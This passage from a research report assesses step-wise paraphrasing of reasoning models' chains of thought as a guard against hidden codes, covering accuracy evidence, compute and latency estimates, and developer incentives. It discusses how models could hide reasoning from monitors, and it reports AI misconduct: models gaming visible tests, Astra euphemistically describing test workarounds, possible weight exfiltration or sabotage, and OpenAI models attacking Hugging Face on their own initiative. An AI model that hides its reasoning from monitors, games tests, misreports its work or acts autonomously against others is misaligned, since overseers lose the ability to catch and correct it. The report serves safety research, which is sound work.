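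This is mildly encouraging for mathematics and slightly concerning for code. But the constraint is much looser than paraphrasing. It leaves the policy's text unchanged, so it can't introduce errors, and it would allow cryptic shorthand made of English words. The result is therefore relevant to the five points in the example above, but not to the four.

A later experiment suggests when such a constraint lowers accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in the language of the question. Removing the reward for language consistency raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. The constraint had reduced accuracy by keeping the model from using the language in which it reasoned best. A policy that already reasons best in ordinary English would lose little accuracy this way, though it would lose more if training gradually shifted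 its best reasoning away from ordinary English.

*Beyond Correctness* comes closer to using a paraphraser, because its extra reward trains the policy to write traces that a second, frozen model (the receiver) can finish after they are truncated. The table compares accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, after training with and without the extra reward.

| Policy | Receiver | Without | With |
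|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The two small gains are close to noise, since the same ordinary training run scores 76.2% in one comparison in the study and 76.8% in another. The Llama losses are larger, and an unfamiliar style can't fully explain them, because the policy and the receiver in the last row come from the same family. The Llama receiver may be worse at mathematics than the Qwen models and so give a less reliable reward. If that is right, a paraphraser's competence in the subject matters more than its size. The smallest receiver caused no loss, although the policy was nearly five times as large.

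The study also offers some evidence that writing for another model can speed up learning. After 40 training steps, Qwen scored 76.2% with the extra reward and 74.5% without it, using about 7% more computation. Ordinary training took 100 steps and 2.3 times as much computation to reach 76.2%. With this method, the receiver's success gives the policy a direct signal that an unfinished trace was useful, but a paraphraser adds no new signal and makes the existing one noisier.

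Two studies of models that process images or video instead rewarded agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), the reward raised the average mathematics score by 1.5 points. In *Video-R2* (2025), adding a stronger reward for agreement clearly lowered accuracy, possibly because the model focused on consistency and explored fewer corrections. Whether such a reward helps or hurts evidently depends on how a developer applies it, so none of these numbers can substitute for a measurement of paraphrasing.

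### The experiment that is missing

The basic experiment needs three training runs that start from the same model and use the same problems, number of attempts per problem and length limits.

| Run | Pauses after each chunk | What the policy reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Its own text |
| Pauses only | Yes | Its own text |
| Paraphraser | Yes | The reworded text |

The difference between the first two runs is the effect of dividing up the reasoning, and the difference between the last two is the effect of rewording it. Researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, because two otherwise identical runs can end a point or two apart. They should also test the ordinary policy with a paraphraser switched on and the paraphraser-trained policy with it switched off. If training has adapted the second policy to paraphrasing, its score should drop much less than the ordinary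 policy's when its reasoning is paraphrased.

Results for mathematics and code need to be reported separately. The mathematics test set has to be large, because detecting a two-percentage-point difference between policies that score around 80% takes roughly 6,300 independent problems per policy at the usual significance level and statistical power. Testing both policies on the same problems would reduce this number, but the 30 AIME problems from a single year would still be far too few.

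On coding tasks, a policy can also earn reward by writing programs that pass only the tests it has seen. Schulz's proposed benchmark for methods of keeping reasoning monitorable therefore holds back a second set of tests. As long as scores on both sets are rising, the speed of improvement measures how much capability a method preserves. If a paraphraser made it harder to game the visible tests, the policy would score lower on them without being any worse at programming, so the comparison should use the hidden tests.

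The runs should then be compared at an equal number of training steps, to show how much the policy learns from the same amount of experience, and at equal computation, to show what a developer gives up on a fixed budget. The computation should include the paraphraser's work and any chunks it has to redo. *Beyond Correctness* reported both comparisons for its own method.

The learning curve matters more than the final score. If noise is the main problem, the paraphrased policy should lag behind and then catch up. If the policy's reasoning becomes too advanced for the paraphraser, the gap should widen late in training, especially on the hardest problems. A fourth run with a stronger paraphraser would help confirm this, since it should raise the policy's maximum score. A constant gap would suggest errors that the policy can't prevent.

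Researchers would also want to know whether the safeguard had worked. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a "paraphrasability" metric, which was negative at every paraphrasing setting tested for a model deliberately trained to encode its reasoning. Measuring it for all the policies, with a paraphraser not used to train any of them, would show how much protection the safeguard had provided in return for the lost accuracy.

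A short experiment could easily be misleading. *Beyond Correctness* compared runs of up to 100 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400, and its accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its traces to about 65,000 tokens. A 100-step comparison would show the initial disruption and perhaps some of the adaptation, but would end long before most of the self-checking appeared. DeepSeek puts the processor time for R1-Zero at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. Three such runs would cost about $600,000 before adding the paraphraser, though researchers could start with a much smaller model.

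## Extra computation and delay in training and deployment

A paraphraser would make those training runs more expensive because it uses compute itself and gives the policy more text to process. If the developer keeps using it after training, it also makes every answer slower and more expensive. Nobody appears to have published measurements of either increase, but standard estimates of how much arithmetic a language model does are enough for a rough approximation.

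### Counting the operations in training

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. Learning from a token also takes a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and needs about four more operations per parameter. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used these figures to count the operations in one step of reinforcement learning.

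Suppose the policy has N parameters and writes L tokens of reasoning. Writing them takes 2NL operations. The trainer then makes two scoring passes over the trace, at 2NL each, to calculate its probability under the policy that wrote it and under a reference model that the policy is meant to stay close to. The update takes another 6NL, with 2NL for the forward pass and 4NL for the backward pass. The total is 12NL.

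The table extends the standard estimate to include a paraphraser with M parameters that writes r tokens for every token it reads. The added arithmetic is original to this report, and nobody has checked it against a real run.

| Work | Ordinary training | With a paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes its reasoning | 2NL | 2NL |
| Paraphraser reads it | 0 | 2ML |
| Paraphraser writes a new version | 0 | 2MrL |
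| Policy reads the new version | 0 | 2NrL |
| Two scoring passes | 4NL | 4N(1 + r)L |
| Update | 6NL | 6N(1 + r)L |
| Total | 12NL | 12N(1 + r)L + 2M(1 + r)L |

The scoring passes and the update include the reworded text because the trainer has to process it as context for the policy's next chunk. Dividing the new total by the old one gives the multiplier for training computation:

(1 + r)(1 + M/6N)

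If the paraphrases are as long as the originals (r = 1), a paraphraser a tenth the size of the policy multiplies training computation by 2.03, and one as large as the policy multiplies it by 2.33. The policy has twice as much text to process, which would double training computation even if the paraphraser needed none, so shrinking the paraphraser saves little.

### What the training estimate leaves out

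The formula ignores prompts and final answers, which the paraphraser doesn't process. Li, Sun and colleagues illustrated their count with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token responses and 32 attempts at each problem. If those responses were all reasoning, a paraphraser would multiply the computation by 1.73 or 1.94 instead of the formula's 2.03 or 2.33. The difference shrinks as traces get longer.

The formula also ignores attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it, which takes up a larger share of the computation in long traces. But a paraphraser with r = 1 would roughly double the policy's attention computation too, so leaving it out changes the multiplier less than it changes the totals.

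Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N and M should count only the parameters in use. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B as a starting model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. If the paraphraser had 8 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, M would be 2.7 times N and the training multiplier would be 2.9, even though the paraphraser has fewer parameters in total.

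The quality of the training software could matter more than any of these factors. The formula assumes that the trainer processes the original chunks and their paraphrases in a single pass, while hiding each original chunk from all later text. A trainer that can't do this has to process every chunk separately, along with all the reworded text before it. For a trace of 50 chunks, it would process 25.5L tokens instead of 2L in each scoring pass and in the update. With a paraphraser a tenth the size of the policy, the whole training step would take about 22 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

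### Counting the operations at deployment

A deployed model only has to write its reasoning, which takes 2NL operations. The paraphraser adds the three extra kinds of reading and writing in the table but no scoring or updating, so the multiplier is

(1 + r)(1 + M/N)

With r = 1, this comes to 2.2 for a paraphraser a tenth the size of the policy and 4 for one of equal size. The paraphraser's size matters much more here than in training, where scoring and updating account for much of the computation. Whole-trace paraphrasing takes the same number of operations as step-wise paraphrasing, since the paraphraser still rewords every token once and the policy reads the result.

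Sheffield and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect frequent paraphrasing to make a model "much more expensive" to run because it ruins the KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for each new token. But they are considering a procedure that rewords the whole trace so far after every step or every few steps, and changing an early sentence invalidates the stored results for everything after it. If the paraphraser rewords each chunk only once, the earlier text stays fixed, and the policy has to replace only the results for the newest chunk.

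If a trace of L tokens has 50 equal steps and the paraphraser rewords everything written so far after each step, the paraphraser reads 25.5L tokens and writes as many, and the policy reads 25.5L tokens of reworded text. The deployment multiplier is then about 32 for a paraphraser a tenth the size of the policy and 78 for one of equal size. Rewording only after every fifth step would reduce the multiplier for the smaller paraphraser to about 8. Repeated rewording would also give the paraphraser up to 50 chances to damage the same line.

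### Why money and time don't follow the counts

Writing a token takes more hardware time than reading one, even though both take about the same number of operations. To write one token, the hardware has to load the model's weights from memory, and it then does very little arithmetic with them. When the model reads a 200-token chunk in parallel, the hardware loads each weight once and uses it 200 times. Writing many rollouts at the same time also spreads each load over many tokens, though seldom over as many.

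Generating the reasoning accounts for only a sixth of the operations in an ordinary training step (2NL out of 12NL), but it takes a much larger share of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generating rollouts took about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time. When Gholipour and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B for 60 steps on 16 processors, generation took 49% of the time, rising to 58% when they lengthened the outputs to imitate extended reasoning. Those runs were small, and the responses were shorter than a reasoning model's usually are.

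If generation accounts for a sixth of the operations but 70% of the time, each of its operations takes about 12 times as long as one in scoring and updating. If it accounts for 90% of the time, each takes 45 times as long. Some of the extra time is spent waiting rather than computing, because a batch isn't complete until its longest rollout finishes.

The operation counts therefore overstate the extra time the policy needs and understate the time the paraphraser needs. Most of the policy's extra work is reading, scoring and updating, which are fast, while the paraphraser mainly generates text, which is slow.

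Prices at deployment differ from the counts for the same reason. Suppose reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, and the price per token is proportional to a model's size.

| Paraphraser's size | Training operations | Deployment operations | Deployment price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the policy's | 2.03 | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| Equal to the policy's | 2.33 | 4 | 2.4 |

The small paraphraser adds 32% to the price, and 20 percentage points of that come from the policy reading the reworded text. Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 estimate of 5% didn't include this reading because they reworded finished answers, which GPT-4 didn't need to read again. The one-fifth ratio is only illustrative, and a developer that runs its own models would have different costs from a customer who pays by the token.

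### How long a user would wait

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, which takes 100 seconds. A paraphraser that writes twice as fast and produces a text of the same length adds 50 seconds. If the reasoning is paraphrased in chunks of 200 tokens, there are 50 handovers. Suppose each takes 0.3 seconds, which covers stopping the policy, sending the chunk, and the time the paraphraser takes to read it and the policy takes to read the new version. The handovers then add 15 seconds, bringing the total to 165 seconds.

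More generally, if the policy writes v tokens a second, the paraphraser writes w, and there are n handovers of h seconds each, the reasoning takes

L/v + rL/w + nh

These speeds are illustrative. Actual speeds depend on the model, the hardware and how many users share it. The trace length is modest by current standards. Every model that Qian and colleagues trained with their new method averaged more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. At the same speeds, a 20,000-token trace would take 330 seconds with the paraphraser and 200 without it.

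The paraphraser's speed affects the delay most. The 10,000-token trace would take 215 seconds if the paraphraser were no faster than the policy, and 125 seconds if it wrote 1,000 tokens a second. Handovers become the larger problem when chunks are short. With 50-token chunks, the 200 handovers would add 60 seconds.

Step-wise paraphrasing is slow because the policy and the paraphraser can't run at the same time. The policy can't generate its second chunk until it receives the reworded first chunk, and the paraphraser can't reword the second chunk until the policy has generated it. Adding more copies of the paraphraser doesn't shorten an individual user's wait, since that user's response never has more than one chunk ready to reword.

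A finished trace has no such dependency, so the developer can divide it into 50 pieces and have 50 copies of the paraphraser reword them simultaneously. Each piece takes one second. After a handover of 0.3 seconds, the policy reads the new trace in parallel, which might take another second.

| Arrangement | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| No paraphraser | 100 seconds |
| Step-wise, 50 chunks | 165 seconds |
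| Whole trace, one copy of the paraphraser | about 151 seconds |
| Whole trace, 50 copies in parallel | about 102 seconds |

Each copy of the paraphraser has the full original trace as input but not the other copies' output, so the same quantity might be "the remainder" in one copy's output and "what is left" in another's. The paraphraser could avoid this by working through the trace in order while the policy is still writing. It writes faster than the policy, so it would finish only a second or so after the policy does. Whole-trace paraphrasing can be fast because the policy continues from its own words throughout, but it also protects less for the same reason.

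A variant of speculative decoding may recover some of the time lost to step-wise paraphrasing. In speculative decoding, a source that uses little compute proposes the next several tokens, and the full model checks them in one parallel pass, keeping those consistent with what it would have written itself. While waiting for the paraphraser, the policy could draft its next chunk from its own wording, then check the draft using the reworded text as context. An exact check would keep information hidden in the original wording from influencing the result. The time saved would depend on how much of the draft survived, and nobody appears to have tried this.

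### How much waiting a training run can hide

A slow rollout doesn't hold up a training run as long as the hardware has other work to do. With hundreds of rollouts in progress, the processors can continue some while the paraphraser rewords chunks from others. The paraphraser also receives many short chunks at once and can process them together. Qian and colleagues observe that many short generations in parallel make better use of the hardware than long rollouts.

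The main limit on this is memory. In the example above, each rollout waits for 65 of its 165 seconds. To keep the policy equally busy, the developer would need about 65% more rollouts in progress, and each takes up space in the KV cache even while it waits. Gholipour and colleagues describe a similar problem with rollouts that pause for external tools, where cache space rather than processing power can become the bottleneck.

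For the longest rollouts, the paraphrasing delay is harder to offset with other work. In synchronous training, the update can't begin until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. At the speeds above, a trace that reached R1-Zero's final limit of about 65,000 tokens would take 11 minutes, or 18 with the paraphraser. By the end, few other rollouts would be left to keep the hardware busy while this one waited for the paraphraser.

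Suppose generation takes 70% to 90% of an ordinary training step, and scoring and updating take the rest. Suppose also that scoring and updating take twice as long with a paraphraser. If no waiting is hidden and generation takes 65% longer, the whole step takes about 1.7 times as long. If batching hides all of the waiting, the step takes 1.1 to 1.3 times as long. The cost of DeepSeek's processor time for R1-Zero, $202,000, would then rise by roughly $20,000 to $150,000, excluding the paraphraser's own hardware.

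Asynchronous training goes further by letting updates begin before all rollouts have finished. Some rollouts then come from an older version of the policy, so the trainer learns from slightly outdated behaviour. A paraphraser makes this worse, because a rollout that takes 65% longer overlaps with 65% more updates. Gholipour and colleagues report that LlamaRL, a system for models with up to 405 billion parameters, allows rollouts to be one update old and corrects for the difference, while another method, VCPO, is reportedly stable at up to 128 updates. They also note that researchers haven't established how quality declines as rollouts age for any type of task, so it is hard to say how much extra delay a run could tolerate.

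A paraphraser could also make existing methods of speeding up generation less effective. SPEC-RL, for example, uses the policy's previous attempt at a problem as a draft for the next. If the paraphraser chooses its wording partly at random, the text before each chunk will differ from last time, and less of the old draft is likely to be usable. The paraphraser's own generation could be sped up by training a small model to draft for it. Drafts for a policy become less accurate as training changes the policy, but a small model that drafts for a frozen paraphraser should remain useful for the entire run.

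### The cost of reaching the same accuracy

The multipliers compare the same number of rollouts, but a developer wants to reach a certain accuracy. Gholipour and colleagues define a training method's efficiency as the resources needed to reach a target quality, since a method that uses less per step may not save resources overall if the policy needs many more steps.

By this standard, the noise that a paraphraser adds to the reward could require more extra computation than running the paraphraser does. In the earlier examples, the policy needed about 1.09, 2 or 6 times as many rollouts, depending on how many traces paraphrasing damaged. With the multiplier of 2.03 included, training would take about 2.2, 4 or 12 times as much computation. The smallest of these increases is tolerable mainly because the paraphraser is accurate, so a larger paraphraser that makes fewer mistakes might reduce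 the total computation.

For comparison, Qian and colleagues tested a method that doubled the computation spent on generating rollouts. They cut each trace off after 90% of its length, had the policy finish it eight times, and used the average result as the reward. Across two models, each trained on mathematics and on code, ordinary training took 30 to 45 steps to reach its best accuracy, and the new method took 16 to 30. Even if each step had required twice as much computation in total, the new method would have used less than ordinary training in two of the four comparisons. The step counts are somewhat noisy, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its benchmark score.

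Doubling the computation was worthwhile there because it made the reward more accurate. On the 2026 AIME, Nemotron reached 95.4% with the new method and 91.5% with ordinary training. A paraphraser takes a similar amount of extra computation but makes the reward less accurate, so a developer shouldn't expect to make up for it by training for fewer steps.

### Long agent tasks

An agent alternates between brief reasoning and tool use, such as running code, over many turns. The paraphraser rewords only the reasoning, so it adds proportionally less computation. If an agent reads three tokens of files and tool output for every token of reasoning it writes, and r = 1, the deployment multiplier falls from 2.2 to 1.3 for the small paraphraser and from 4 to 1.75 for the large one. The training multipliers fall to 1.26 and 1.33, respectively.

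The delay can also be smaller. A coding agent might take 200 turns, each with 300 tokens of reasoning followed by a 10-second test. At the earlier speeds, a turn takes 13 seconds and the paraphraser adds 1.8, so the task takes 49 minutes instead of 43.

The developer may be able to avoid even those six minutes by paraphrasing the reasoning that led up to a test while the test runs. The paraphrase will be ready long before the test finishes, and the agent can then read it together with the result. A tool call is also a natural place to end a chunk, so the developer wouldn't need special tags. But if the tool responds in half a second, the agent still has to wait another 1.3 seconds for the paraphrase, which makes a turn 37% longer.

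This arrangement works less well for agents that think for a long time between actions. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens before its first tool call would do all of that reasoning in its own words, unless the developer interrupted it to paraphrase along the way, which would add delay. Agents can also hide information in programs and other files that the paraphraser has to leave unchanged, then read it back later.

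Delays matter more when the environment keeps running while the agent waits for a paraphrase. An agent repairing a failed server, or using a website that logs it out after a few minutes, may do worse simply because it is slower. During training, that would lower the reward even if every paraphrase were perfect.

### Ways to economise

The most obvious way to save computation is to use a smaller paraphraser. This has little effect on the number of operations in training but nearly halves it at deployment, and a smaller model usually generates text faster. However, it may garble reasoning that is too difficult for it and limit the policy's accuracy.

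Running the same paraphraser at lower numerical precision may be a better trade-off. Gholipour and colleagues describe methods that run the policy at lower precision, but the probabilities used to generate the rollouts then differ from the ones the trainer calculates, and the trainer has to correct for the mismatch. A paraphraser doesn't have this problem because its probabilities aren't used in the update. Lower precision could still add some errors to the paraphrases, and a developer would have to check that it didn't corrupt formulas.

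The paraphraser could also use the original chunk as a draft for speculative decoding. If it copies equations and code exactly, many of its tokens are already in the draft, and an exact check leaves its output unchanged. This would save the most time on symbol-heavy text and the least on prose that the paraphraser rewords thoroughly. Drafting from existing text doesn't always help, and in one system in the survey, a simple form of it was slower than ordinary decoding.

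Shorter paraphrases reduce almost every source of extra computation and delay. If they were half as long as the originals, the training multiplier would fall from 2.03 to about 1.5 and the deployment multiplier from 2.2 to 1.65. But a paraphraser that has to halve the length will probably drop checks, doubts and intermediate results that the policy needs.

Larger chunks save little time because the paraphraser still has to reword every token. With chunks of 1,000 tokens instead of 200, the 10,000-token trace takes 153 seconds instead of 165, and the number of operations stays the same. Larger chunks also weaken the protection, which matters more than the time saved. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could do a great deal of hidden reasoning between infrequent paraphrases and then state the result in plain words.

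A developer could also paraphrase only some rollouts. Paraphrasing a quarter of them would reduce the training multiplier from 2.03 to 1.26. If the paraphraser acts on a share s of rollouts, the average scores in the earlier example are 85 − 34s for private shorthand and 80 − 4s for plain English. Plain English scores higher once s exceeds one sixth, so a quarter appears to be enough.

That calculation assumes that the policy writes the same way in every rollout. It could instead learn to write English after seeing a paraphrase and shorthand after seeing its own words, since von Recum and colleagues' classifiers show that a model represents the two kinds of text differently. Paraphrasing a random quarter of the chunks in every rollout would make this harder, because the policy couldn't predict which chunks would be paraphrased. But it could repeat a hidden message in several chunks and expect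 one copy to survive. If the developer paraphrases a random sample of whole rollouts, it should paraphrase either all the attempts at a given problem or none of them. Otherwise, the trainer would penalise attempts merely because they had been paraphrased.

Sampling is more promising as a check on a deployed model. Sheffield and colleagues suggest running some tasks both with and without a paraphraser and looking for substantial differences in the results. This could reveal a model that needs hidden reasoning to sabotage many research papers in small ways, but it could easily miss one that uses hidden reasoning for a single serious act, such as copying its own weights out of the company.

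A developer can save the most computation and time by using the paraphraser in only one phase. Schulz suggests training without it and switching it on at deployment, which avoids the overhead in training but gives the policy no chance to adapt to reworded text. A developer could instead train with the paraphraser and switch it off afterwards, limiting the overhead to a single training run, however many people later use the model. Reward would not have favoured codes that paraphrasing destroys, but the deployed model could still use hidden features of its own text. It would also be working from long stretches of its own wording for the first time since reinforcement learning began, so the developer would have to test whether it remained accurate.

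## Whether frontier developers would accept the cost

Developers have several reasons to refuse. A paraphraser roughly doubles the arithmetic in each step of reinforcement learning and may lower accuracy, and competitors can train without one. If it works, its only benefit to the developer is preventing hidden codes, and nobody has shown that a released model relies on one. There is also little pressure to act now, because people can still read most of what reasoning models write.

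In a broader forecast in 2025, Kokotajlo expected researchers to find, within a few years, that scaling up reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into an alien but more efficient language, or that models do better when they reason partly in internal numbers instead of words. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind, or agree among themselves and with governments to keep it. Kokotajlo doubted they would make the effort to agree and expected most or all of them to give up readable reasoning.

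His forecast covers every way of keeping reasoning readable, and some of those cost far less than a paraphraser. Most of the public evidence about how companies make such choices comes from OpenAI, so it may not apply to other developers.

### How far behind a developer would fall

A developer can translate extra computation into lost time. Suppose that a safeguard multiplies the computation needed to train a given model by m, and that the computation a developer can afford grows by a factor of g each year. The developer then reaches each level of ability later than an otherwise identical competitor, by

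log m / log g years

If g is 4 and a paraphraser doubles the computation, the lag is about six months. It falls to about two and a half months if reinforcement learning accounts for a third of training computation, and rises to a year if paraphrasing errors make learning so noisy that the whole run needs four times as much computation. These figures are illustrative, but even the smallest lag would matter to companies that release new models every few months.

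Developers also have a strong incentive to move reasoning out of the written chain of thought, because doing so can save computation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a looped transformer in part of its network. The model passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing more text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that halved its computation this way would need about a quarter as much as one that doubled it with a paraphraser. The saving in Astra is not public.

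OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

### What competitors are free to do

No industry standard requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The authors and endorsers included prominent researchers at leading laboratories, but they took part as individuals and made no commitments on behalf of their employers.

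The reaction to Astra shows how weak such an understanding is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the early reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy its design and take it further. Kokotajlo made the same point to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

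A standard needs a shared measurement, and OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results. This makes it easier to see which developers are falling behind on readability, but nothing in the release requires them to catch up.

Whether a developer accepts the cost also depends partly on support inside the company. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. They had been raising concerns about whether its models' reasoning would stay legible, and two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were corresponding authors on the 2025 paper. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The employees dispute this. Because the reason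 is disputed, the dismissals are poor evidence of what OpenAI would spend on readable reasoning, but the company has lost three people who might have argued for spending more.

Frontier developers might paraphrase the chain of thought even if they were free not to, since companies sometimes adopt costly safeguards alone. They are more likely to do so when the danger looks urgent.

### How readable reasoning is now

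In December 2025, the danger did not look urgent. OpenAI had built 13 evaluations to test whether a monitor can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a planted hint or cheated on a coding task, and found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In two of OpenAI's own frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to "meaningfully degrade" monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might. Two runs are limited evidence, and an average over many evaluations can hide a decline on tasks that need little written reasoning.

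OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) pointed the same way. It tested controllability, OpenAI's term for whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this would presumably also struggle to disguise its thoughts. The 13 models tested followed the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their reasoning traces. More reinforcement learning seemed to reduce controllability, since one open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

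Schulz judged in 2025 that no current model had been shown to encode its reasoning to a significant degree unless specifically instructed or trained to do so. OpenAI's o3 came closest, using ordinary words in such unusual ways that its reasoning resembled a dialect.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives controllability for traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The range from March was not matched for length, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is large. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier pattern, and OpenAI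 had not found out why.

OpenAI doesn't expect the trend to stop. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reported that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

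In early 2026, a developer could reasonably have put off adding a paraphraser because models' reasoning was readable and seemed likely to stay that way. There is now much less reason to expect it to remain readable.

### Whether a paraphraser would address the decline

A decline in monitorability is a reason to act, but not necessarily to use a paraphraser. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to shorter traces that leave out the evidence a monitor needs, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. Several of the gaps in monitorability between Astra and its predecessor largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A paraphraser can only reword what the policy has written, so it can't recover a step that the policy didn't write down.

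Paraphrasing could even make this problem worse. A paraphraser can garble only the steps that are written down, so a policy that can solve part of a problem without writing it out would earn slightly more reward by writing less. Nobody has tested whether the effect is large enough to matter.

Paraphrasing would also leave some of the remaining decline in place. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modular design, whereas its predecessor had more openly called it a way around the constraint. A faithful paraphrase would preserve Astra's euphemism. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Its trace described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly with the name of an official. Paraphrasing that trace would have reworded the descriptions without revealing any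 reasoning about the question.

A paraphraser removes codes hidden in the wording, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra uses any. When a task required written reasoning, the model did not seem able to hide that reasoning in unrelated text. This agrees with the distillation tests on Claude, in which training on paraphrased traces barely reduced the students' performance. Both findings make a paraphraser less useful to these companies for now.

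The benefit of readable reasoning is much better established. It has helped monitors catch cheating, and it has helped people investigate a serious incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' reasoning had been one of the only ways to work out what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. An executive can cite cases like these when asking for money for monitoring. If a paraphraser prevented a code from ever forming, there would be no such case to cite, and the company would see only the computation used and any accuracy lost.

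A developer might still value a paraphraser as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz describes a version in which the developer shows first that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought, and second that a monitor would notice dangerous reasoning within it. A paraphraser supports the second claim by giving some reason to believe that the words carry no hidden meaning. But Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. If that growth continues, the first claim will fail before the second, which is the one a paraphraser supports.

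### What OpenAI has been willing to pay

OpenAI has directly discussed using more computation to make a model's reasoning easier to read. Its December 2025 study trained a family of models whose pretraining computation ranged over a factor of 100, then compared them at different levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation in total, and OpenAI called the extra computation a "monitorability tax."

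Suppose the larger model uses 10 units of computation per token and needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, for a total of 10,000 units. The smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000 units, or 60% more. The larger model could have generated 1,600 tokens with the same computation. It might then have scored slightly higher than the smaller model while remaining harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the same term for this small loss of ability at equal computation.

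OpenAI wrote that accepting such a tax may become necessary as models improve and take on higher-stakes work. Its study left out waiting time. In the example, a smaller model that wrote three times as fast would still take 2.7 times as long to answer. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

This tax is easier to accept than a paraphraser's because a developer can accept it only for sensitive tasks, or drop it at any time, without changing how it trains its models. Even so, OpenAI's latest flagship, Astra, writes substantially shorter traces at medium effort than its predecessor, although OpenAI's own evaluations show that longer traces are generally easier to monitor.

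OpenAI has accepted a continuing expense for a different safety measure. It now runs a misalignment monitor on all external uses of Astra that involve tools, "with significant compute cost", as well as on its internal traffic. OpenAI doesn't give a figure. This is the best public evidence that a frontier developer will pay for safety on every use of a model while competitors are free not to. But a monitor doesn't change the model's text, so it can't lower a benchmark score. OpenAI could also switch to a cheaper monitor at any time, whereas a policy trained to work with a paraphraser may have to be retrained to work without it.

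### Why a pause is easier to accept

Developers showed in 2026 that they were willing to slow down for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI imposed stricter controls on training and evaluation. It later tightened them further for Astra, adding isolation, encryption and monitoring of everything the model does with tools, and paused any noncompliant workload until it met the requirements.

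But a pause is temporary, and training resumes at its old rate once the safeguards are in place. In the meantime, researchers can keep working, the company can go on selling its existing models, and some of the processors can do other jobs. A paraphraser slows training for as long as the developer uses it. If it doubles the computation for reinforcement learning, it does so for every later model too, and the extra computation grows with the size of the runs.

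The reasons for pausing also differ from the reasons for paraphrasing. OpenAI paused because its models had already attacked another company, and its rules set out the conditions for resuming work. A paraphraser guards against something that developers have looked for and not found. The pauses therefore show that a visible incident can outweigh competitive pressure for a while, but they are weak evidence that a developer would accept a permanent burden without one.

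### Keeping reasoning away from graders

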